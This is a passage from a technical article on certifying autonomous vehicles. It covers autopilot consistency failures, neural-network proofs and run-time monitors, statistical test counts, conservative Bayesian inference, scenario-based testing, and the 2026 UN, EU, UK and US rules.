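All eight also had what Li and colleagues call transition failures, in which the car went when it should have waited. The failure rate reached 71.5% for Transfuser at intersections with yield signs. A car that waits safely when the other vehicle is very close, but pulls out and crashes when it is slightly further away, has passed a harder test and failed an easier one. Li and colleagues don't count these failures as irrational, but if the declared class requires crashes to be ordered by distance, probably none of the eight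 belongs to it.

An autopilot is determinate if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every state along the way. For example, if a determinate autopilot can brake from 30 m/s and stop in time, it can also stop in time when it starts braking from the point where its speed had dropped to 27.5 m/s. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL was determinate when braking, and none was when accelerating.

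In one test, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s and crossed safely ahead of a vehicle 27.6 metres from the crossing point. After 2.7 metres, its speed was 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that state, the car accelerated less and collided.

This result suggests that the autopilot's behaviour depends on something missing from the recorded state, perhaps a memory of earlier decisions. If so, the state s in the testing model has to include that memory, or runs that look like the same scenario can have different results.

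*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) defines rationality partly by two requirements that tests could check. An agent should behave similarly in logically equivalent situations, and if it succeeds in one scenario, it should also succeed in a comparable easier one. Sifakis reports no new experiments, but argues that failures of the second requirement cast doubt on worst-case testing in general. He also argues that observed behaviour can't establish rationality, because that requires evidence of what the agent knows and how it decides. He therefore proposes agents that keep their goals, rules and picture of the world in an explicit knowledge base that an assessor can read, but acknowledges that this alone wouldn't guarantee that the knowledge is correct.

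### Proof, design and monitoring

A proof can cover scenarios that nobody has tested. Constraint solvers can determine whether a neural network has a property over a whole range of inputs, but only for small networks. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that approximate methods work with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while state-of-the-art networks had at least several million. Some methods for larger networks compute bounds from a limit on the network's rate of change. Others rely on sampling, so their guarantees are statistical and depend on the number of samples.

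The simplest way to calculate an upper limit on a network's rate of change is to multiply the limits for its layers. If each of ten layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the whole network can enlarge it at most 1,024 times. The true maximum may be much smaller. If the calculated limit is ten times too high, the simple grid for three variables requires 1,000 times as many tests.

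The tester also needs a limit for the safety margin of the whole run, not just for the network's output. A car responds to its surroundings many times during a run, and each response affects the next input. If each step can enlarge a difference by 10%, 100 steps can enlarge it by a factor of almost 14,000. Sifakis similarly points out that proofs about neural networks establish properties such as local robustness (the output stays the same when an input changes slightly), but not the safety of the whole system.

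Engineers can also design a system to have the required property. Li and colleagues show that an autopilot is determinate if it computes each manoeuvre by repeatedly applying one function to the current state. Braking at a constant rate b meets this condition, because the squared speed v² falls by 2b for every metre travelled, wherever the braking began. Similarly, an emergency brake that activates whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds follows an order of danger by design.

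However, an ordered braking rule doesn't guarantee ordered crashes, because low sun may still blind the camera. Design evidence therefore has to cover perception, control and the vehicle's movement together. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how designers could guarantee rationality for end-to-end AI.

Another approach is to add a run-time monitor, which checks the system during use and can reject an input or switch to a simpler controller. The monitor is then part of f, so the combined system can belong to a class that the original controller doesn't. For example, a monitor could brake whenever the gap to the car ahead falls to the stopping distance. The tester wouldn't need to know anything about the learned controller, but would have to justify assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and how closely other drivers cut in.

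Such a rule is harder to write for a network that recognises objects in images. Bensalem and colleagues propose grouping recorded inputs into boxes according to how the network processed them and whether its decisions were correct. The monitor accepts a new input if it falls into a box of correct decisions and rejects it if it falls into a box of incorrect ones. The recorded samples limit how strong the guarantee can be. By the zero-failure rule, 300 independent correct decisions in a box show that the error rate there is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Bensalem and colleagues leave the calculation for the whole monitor to future work.

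A monitor may not reduce the testing needed if the only evidence for it comes from tests. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of scenarios and the tester wants to show that the monitor catches at least 99.9% of those failures. The monitor must catch about 3,000 failures without missing any, which takes about 300,000 tests. If the backup controller always works, the risk is then below one in 100,000. But 300,000 failure-free tests of the complete system would have shown the same thing. The monitor reduces testing only if its design gives the tester another reason to trust it.

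### Where the worst-case risk bound comes from

Capito and colleagues call the worst-case risk bound r̄ for a testing programme "readily obtainable" in practice, but describe no procedure for obtaining it.

The tester could base r̄ on the results of earlier vehicles. Suppose the tester knows the exact risks of K earlier vehicles and sets r̄ to the highest of them. If a new vehicle is a random draw from the same population, the probability that its risk exceeds r̄ is at most 1/(K + 1). Reducing this limit to 5% takes 19 earlier vehicles. With three, as in Capito and colleagues' experiment with the NADE traffic simulation, the limit is 25%. A new design may not resemble a random draw from the old ones, for example if a manufacturer replaces a modular autopilot with end-to-end AI.

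The programme could instead test every new vehicle before admitting it, since establishing a rough upper limit on risk takes much less testing than estimating the risk precisely. If a car fails at most 37 of 5,000 random tests, its risk is below 1% at 95% confidence. A car with a true risk of 0.5% has about a 99% chance of meeting this standard. With r̄ set to 0.01, another 75,500 tests are then enough to estimate the risk to within 0.001. The total of 80,500 is less than the 106,000 or so that the empirical Bernstein inequality requires without r̄ when about 1% of tests fail. However, each stage has a 5% chance of error, so the combined chance can be as high as 10%.

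The entry test is much less useful for very safe systems. Showing that r̄ is one in a million takes at least 3 million tests, and by then a tester who only wanted to know whether the risk was below one in a million would already know.

Capito and colleagues suggest overestimating r̄ when in doubt, and acknowledge that this makes testing less efficient. In plain random testing, raising r̄ from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubles the number of tests, from 75,500 to about 147,000. In their importance-sampling algorithm, the number of tests grows at least as fast as r̄⁴, so doubling r̄ multiplies it by at least 16. If the proof is corrected by replacing r̄ with √r̄, the number grows at least as fast as r̄², so doubling r̄ multiplies it by at least four.

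### When a system leaves its class

Because f includes the software, evidence that one version of a vehicle belonged to a class doesn't automatically apply to the next. This problem is common with learned systems because, as Bensalem and colleagues explain, developers continually improve them with data collected during use.

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. A monitor that depends only on measured distances may remain valid if the update leaves the monitor, sensors and brakes unchanged. Repeating old tests isn't enough to show that a guarantee still holds for the whole system. If an update makes the system fail in one of every 100,000 scenarios, a random set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing every failure.

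Engineers can retest less if they can prove which scenarios the update affects. Suppose the update can change the car's behaviour only in scenarios with a total probability of 0.001. To show that it adds less than one in a million to the risk, testers must show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the affected scenarios fail. That takes about 3,000 failure-free tests drawn from those scenarios, instead of 3 million drawn from all of them. This reduction depends on analysing the software, because using random tests to show that the update changes nothing else would again take millions of runs.

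A system can also leave its class without any change to its software. The worst-case risk bound depends on p, so it can rise when a car moves to another city. If no scenario is more than three times as common in the new city as in the old one, r̄ can at most triple. Monotonicity and limits on the rate of change don't depend on how often scenarios occur, but they apply only to the variables that the tester included.

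Other details of the surroundings can matter too. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole layout on the map, keeping relative distances and speeds the same. In Li and colleagues' own merge test, LMDrive joined the road ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second vehicle 45 metres away, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe here, but the change in behaviour shows that evidence from scenes with one approaching vehicle may not apply to scenes with two.

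## Declared classes in the safety certification of autonomous systems

Regulators approve an autonomous vehicle for particular operating conditions, in a particular design and software version, and up to a level of risk they will tolerate. These limits determine what the manufacturer has to show, but most don't reduce the amount of testing needed to show it.

### Limits on conditions, on the system and on risk

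An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. If D is the set of scenarios inside the ODD and P(D) is their total nominal probability, the tester replaces p with

p_D(x) = p(x)/P(D) for x in D, and 0 for every other x

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) changes the risk but not the formulas for plain random testing. Suppose a car fails in one run in 100,000, snow accounts for 2% of runs, and 90% of the failures happen in snow. Excluding snow from the ODD reduces the risk to about one in a million. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 still takes about 300,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence, but the car's chance of passing them all rises from 5% to 74%.

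The car must also detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). If it fails to detect one snowfall in 100 and keeps driving, the risk rises by about a tenth.

A narrower ODD reduces the number of tests for methods that have to cover the whole range of scenarios. In the earlier example with a limited rate of change, a grid of 1,000 cut-ins proved that the car never failed. Halving the range of each of the three variables reduces the grid to 125. But a narrower ODD can require more tests if regulators compare the car with human drivers in the same conditions. If people crash a fifth as often on dry motorways as elsewhere, the limit for a car that drives only there is a fifth as high, and the zero-failure rule requires five times as many tests.

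An ODD doesn't determine p. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that an ODD lists conditions without giving their frequencies. Two taxi companies could use the same car in the same ODD and have different risks because one drives mostly by day and the other mostly by night. Guaranteeing low risk under every possible distribution within the ODD would require showing that the car never fails there, because p could be concentrated on any scenario in which it does.

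Limits on the system restrict f. Naming a software version ensures that all the test results belong to one system, as the formulas require. But the name gives the tester no information about how that version behaves, so the lower bounds for black boxes still apply. A limit on the architecture can reduce the testing needed, but only if it guarantees something about the failures. For example, engineers might prove that a run-time monitor prevents every collision below a certain speed.

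The tolerated risk is the ε in the zero-failure rule, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. The worst-case risk bound r̄ is different, because the tester must know that it is true before using it. If a regulator requires a risk below one in a million, that requirement is not evidence that any car meets it.

### The rules in December 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for two regulations on fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

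Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object. If more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe for its intended use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises the drafts, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A guidance document to help authorities judge the evidence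 consistently went to the World Forum in November.

The European Union already has binding rules, which it amended in March 2026. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

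The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet general federal safety standards, and in May 2026 Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft global text. In July it began consulting on guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that consultation will end in July 2027 at the earliest.

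Two voluntary standards also influence how companies prepare their evidence. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain, and ISO 34502 describes scenario-based testing for limited-access highways.

| Rules | What the applicant declares | What the tests cover | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | ODD, safety management system, safety case | Simulation, track and road tests, with an official review of the safety case | The manufacturer monitors vehicles in use and reports safety events |
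| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ODD, safety concept, absence of unreasonable risk | Listed scenarios, track and road driving, deliberately induced faults | Relevant software changes need a new identifier, and the authority reassesses sensor changes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Where and when the vehicle can drive itself | Whether it can do so safely and legally | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
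| US federal rules | Compliance with general vehicle standards | No federal test of the driving system before sale | Manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects |
| UL 4600 | Safety case, including the ODD | Tests of the developer's choice, with an independent assessment of the case | The developer reviews the safety case |
| ISO 34502 | Foreseeable scenarios within the ODD | Critical scenarios involving perception, traffic or vehicle control | The standard covers development, not the approval of later versions |

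None of the six promises that a system's failure probability is below a stated number at a stated level of confidence.

### What an EU approval covers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes a rule for the cut-in. The automated car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters its lane, the time to collision is above

v/(2b) + ρ + τ/2

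Here v is the closing speed, b is the car's maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. The limit is 1.64 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h and 1.41 seconds at 50 km/h. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

This rule requires the car to pass in a whole region of scenarios, however often they occur, so it doesn't depend on p. A few tests can't show that the car meets the rule unless we assume something about the scenarios between them. Even if we assume that a car that passes one scenario also passes every less critical one, passing at the two limits just given leaves a gap. The car must also avoid a collision at 55 km/h and 1.55 seconds, but this cut-in is faster than one of the passed tests and allows less time than the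 other, so neither test covers it. The assumption is also doubtful, since five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested failed some scenarios after passing more critical ones.

The manufacturer also has to show that the car doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second requirement can take far more testing. Suppose there are 50 types of scenario and the limit is one failure in 10,000. Showing that the car meets this limit in traffic as a whole takes about 30,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. Showing it for each of the 50 types, at the same confidence, takes about 30,000 tests per type, or 1.5 million in total. The claim for each type then also holds in any city that differs only in how often each type occurs.

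The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as a possible overall criterion for allowing a system onto the market, though manufacturers may justify a different one. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 92 million for American drivers in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a car meets this criterion would take 30 million hours of operation without a death.

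Fleets can't accumulate those hours quickly. The EU small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to reach the total, and its software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

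The registration limit does reduce the harm if a system's safety has been overestimated. Those 1,500 cars would drive about 5.5 million hours a year. If their fatality rate were ten times the suggested criterion, they would cause about five or six deaths a year, while a fleet of a million cars would cause thousands at the same rate. The 2026 amendment is a step towards lifting the limit, first for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, where a collision should usually do less damage.

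The approval relies on documents, spot checks and tests chosen by the authority. If these satisfy the authority, the remaining risk counts as acceptable under the regulation, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety. The application form has an entry for the uncertainty of the results but doesn't specify how much is allowed.

The rules on software make it easier to tell which f a result belongs to. When a vehicle records a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, it must also record an identifier for the software present, so investigators can count failures separately for each identifier. But the identifier must change only if an update alters a function that the regulation covers, so two versions that the manufacturer considers equivalent can share an identifier and still respond differently in rare scenarios.

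### Combining a prior belief with road miles

A manufacturer usually knows something about its car before testing it on the road, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple emergency system that can stop the car if the main software makes a mistake. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, take account of such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. (Xingyu Zhao, the first author of this paper and the 2025 one, is not the Zhao of the lane-change study.)

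Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers could justify a complete distribution, and when testing produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some goal g, and uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest final confidence.

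Suppose the car drives n miles without a fatality, and the assessor wants to claim that its fatality rate is at most ε, which is higher than g. We can find the least favourable prior as follows:

1. Of all the rates at or below g, a rate of exactly g makes n miles without a fatality least likely, so the prior puts all of θ there.
2. Of all the rates above ε, one only just above it makes such a record most likely, so the prior puts the remaining 1 − θ there.
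3. Any probability placed between g and ε would increase confidence in the claim, so the prior puts none there.

By Bayes' theorem, the final confidence is then

c = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives, to a very close approximation,

n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / (ε − g)

Zhao and colleagues set ε to the American rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal g to a rate 100 times lower. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal, the logarithm is ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75, and 69 million fatality-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers. RAND's calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles. The table shows how the required number of miles depends on the prior belief.

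| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road tests, and for one who starts at 90%, the 69 million miles only reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%.

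Like a declared class, the prior belief restricts which systems the tester has to consider, but it makes dangerous ones improbable instead of excluding them. It can also be wrong. Suppose a regulator applies the 69-million-mile rule to many car designs. Every maker claims 90% confidence that its design meets the goal, but only half the designs do, and the rest are slightly worse than human drivers. Of the designs that complete the miles without a fatality, about 32% would be worse than human drivers, instead of the expected 5%.

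The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal g, however many miles the car drives, because the stated belief allows the true rate to be exactly g. A single fatality also greatly increases the miles required. The least favourable prior then moves the probability θ from g to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because an almost perfect car would be very unlikely to have had a fatality. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. With 90% prior confidence, the same claim about human drivers then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. If the floor were a thousand times lower, it would require 2.2 billion, although nobody could tell the two floors apart by testing.

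The calculation also assumes a constant fatality rate per mile, but a software update can change that rate. Companies sometimes predict later performance with models of how software improves as engineers fix faults. Zhao and colleagues fitted several of these models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, in which control passes from the car to a human driver. They found the models useful for planning, but not for certifying very low rates of serious failure. If the latest update had made the car far more dangerous, the models' predictions would not change until the next failure.

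### What operation alone can show

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how far failure-free operation can support claims of extreme reliability. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, which a flat prior represents, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t/(t + s)

so there is only an even chance that it will repeat its record. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the assessor must first observe a billion hours, or about 114,000 years for one machine. Aircraft standards of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour are of this order.

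Under the same flat prior, a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality has a 50% chance of driving another 69 million without one. Under the least favourable prior in the worked example, the chance is about 97%. The driving record is the same, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand.

Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much evidence from outside road testing would be needed to get around Littlewood and Strigini's limit, but it doesn't remove the limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from autonomous vehicles. A verified emergency system is a promising source of evidence for such beliefs, but engineers would still have to show that it covers the failures that matter, including those caused by faulty sensors.

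### Measuring failures per scenario

Most certification rules use scenarios instead of miles, and a list of passed scenarios doesn't have an obvious failure rate. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn according to their frequencies within the ODD. This is the same quantity as r*. If testers divide the ODD into types of scenario D₁ to D_k, then

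r* = Σ P(Dᵢ) rᵢ

where rᵢ is the probability of failure in scenarios of type i. A tester can use importance sampling within each type, but needs the frequencies P(Dᵢ) to combine the results. Without them, even a programme that covers every type can't say how often the car will fail.

Zhao and colleagues then ask whether scenario-based testing makes cars safer than mile-based testing, which takes scenarios as they occur in traffic. They adapt an older model of software debugging, assuming that the car has a single fault and that engineers repair it perfectly if testing reveals it. They conclude that neither approach is always better.

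Suppose a programme has 2,000 tests and 20 types of scenario. Scenario-based testing gives each type 100 tests, while mile-based testing allocates tests in proportion to traffic. If a fault affects 1% of scenarios in a type that makes up 0.1% of traffic, scenario-based testing has a 37% chance of missing it and mile-based testing has a 98% chance. If the fault instead affects 0.1% of scenarios in a type that makes up half of traffic, scenario-based testing has a 90% chance of missing it and mile-based testing has a 37% chance. If the tests within each type follow the frequencies in traffic, dividing the tests equally among types makes finding the fault more likely when the faulty type accounts for less than 1/20 of traffic.

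The second fault is also 50 times more likely to cause a failure in use. A method that finds many faults can therefore leave a car more dangerous than one that finds a few faults that often cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

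The model is deliberately simple and leaves out the new faults that real repairs can introduce. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether a scenario is the best unit, since a trip might be easier to define and to compare with human driving.

Scenario-based programmes rely heavily on simulation, and the paper proposes a way to check whether simulated results match real ones. A simulator passes if its estimated risk is probably within a stated tolerance of the estimate from road tests. In a worked example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in near misses (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails at a tolerance of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence. An improved version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

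The improved simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios, which give an estimated risk of 2.83% with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. The paper states that this narrow interval applies only to the simulated risk. The road estimate lies outside it, and a tolerance of 2 percentage points around 2.83% would allow anything from 0.83% to 4.83%. The check is even weaker for rare failures. If 500 road tests and 2,000 simulations both produce no crashes, the estimates match, but this would probably happen even if the real risk were one in 10,000 and the simulator could never produce a crash. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and call for separate evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

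### Shared or tailored tests?

A certification programme could give every manufacturer the same tests or design different tests for each system. Shared tests seem fairer and make comparisons more efficient. Suppose one car fails 2% of scenarios, another fails 1.5%, and both fail in 1.4%. Measuring the difference between their risks to a given precision takes about five times as many tests when each car gets separate randomly drawn scenarios as when both cars get the same ones. Shared scenarios that both cars fail don't affect the difference, so they add no noise.

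But if manufacturers know what is on a fixed list of tests, they can adjust their software until it passes every item, and the passes then give little information about other scenarios. Regulators can avoid this by publishing the distribution p and drawing new scenarios from it after the manufacturer has submitted the final software. They can use the same scenarios for all the cars submitted together.

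A list of supposedly difficult scenarios can also favour one design over another. The two controllers for the walking robot Cassie were vulnerable to pushes from different directions, so a list that concentrated on pushes from the rear left would have made the neural network look worse than it was. Drawing scenarios at random from p avoids this bias but requires far more tests when failures are rare.

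Tailored tests can be much faster because the tester can look for each system's own weaknesses. The results for two cars are still comparable in principle, even if the cars never face the same scenario. Importance sampling can use a different test distribution q for each car and still estimate both risks under the same scenario distribution p. In practice, a tester who misses one car's main weakness will underestimate its risk, so the car whose weaknesses are harder to find appears safer.

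A programme can combine the two approaches by drawing half of each car's tests from p and tailoring the other half. The scenarios drawn from p are the same for every car. Even if the tailored tests are useless, this at most about doubles the number of tests. When they work well, they can reduce the uncertainty further and show engineers what to fix.

The EU rules for automated parking combine shared and tailored tests. The European Commission lists basic scenarios, which the manufacturer selects and adapts to its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios. Adapting the scenarios is sensible because car parks have different layouts, but it makes results harder to compare. In one test, an object appears in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object, which represents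 the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, so two cars can pass the same test with objects of different sizes.

The eight locations also provide very little statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample of real encounters, eight passes would show only that the probability of failure is below 31%, at 95% confidence. The tests are more useful for checking that the system has the functions its documents describe.

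Different operational design domains make it hard to compare cars even when the testing is perfect. Suppose one car drives only in dry weather and fails in one run per million. A second car also drives in rain, which makes up 20% of its runs, and fails in two runs per million overall. The first car has half the overall failure rate, but if the second fails in eight runs per million in rain, it fails in only 0.5 per million in dry weather and is the safer car in the conditions they share. A regulator can make this comparison only if manufacturers report results separately for each set of conditions, with the number of tests as well as the number of failures.
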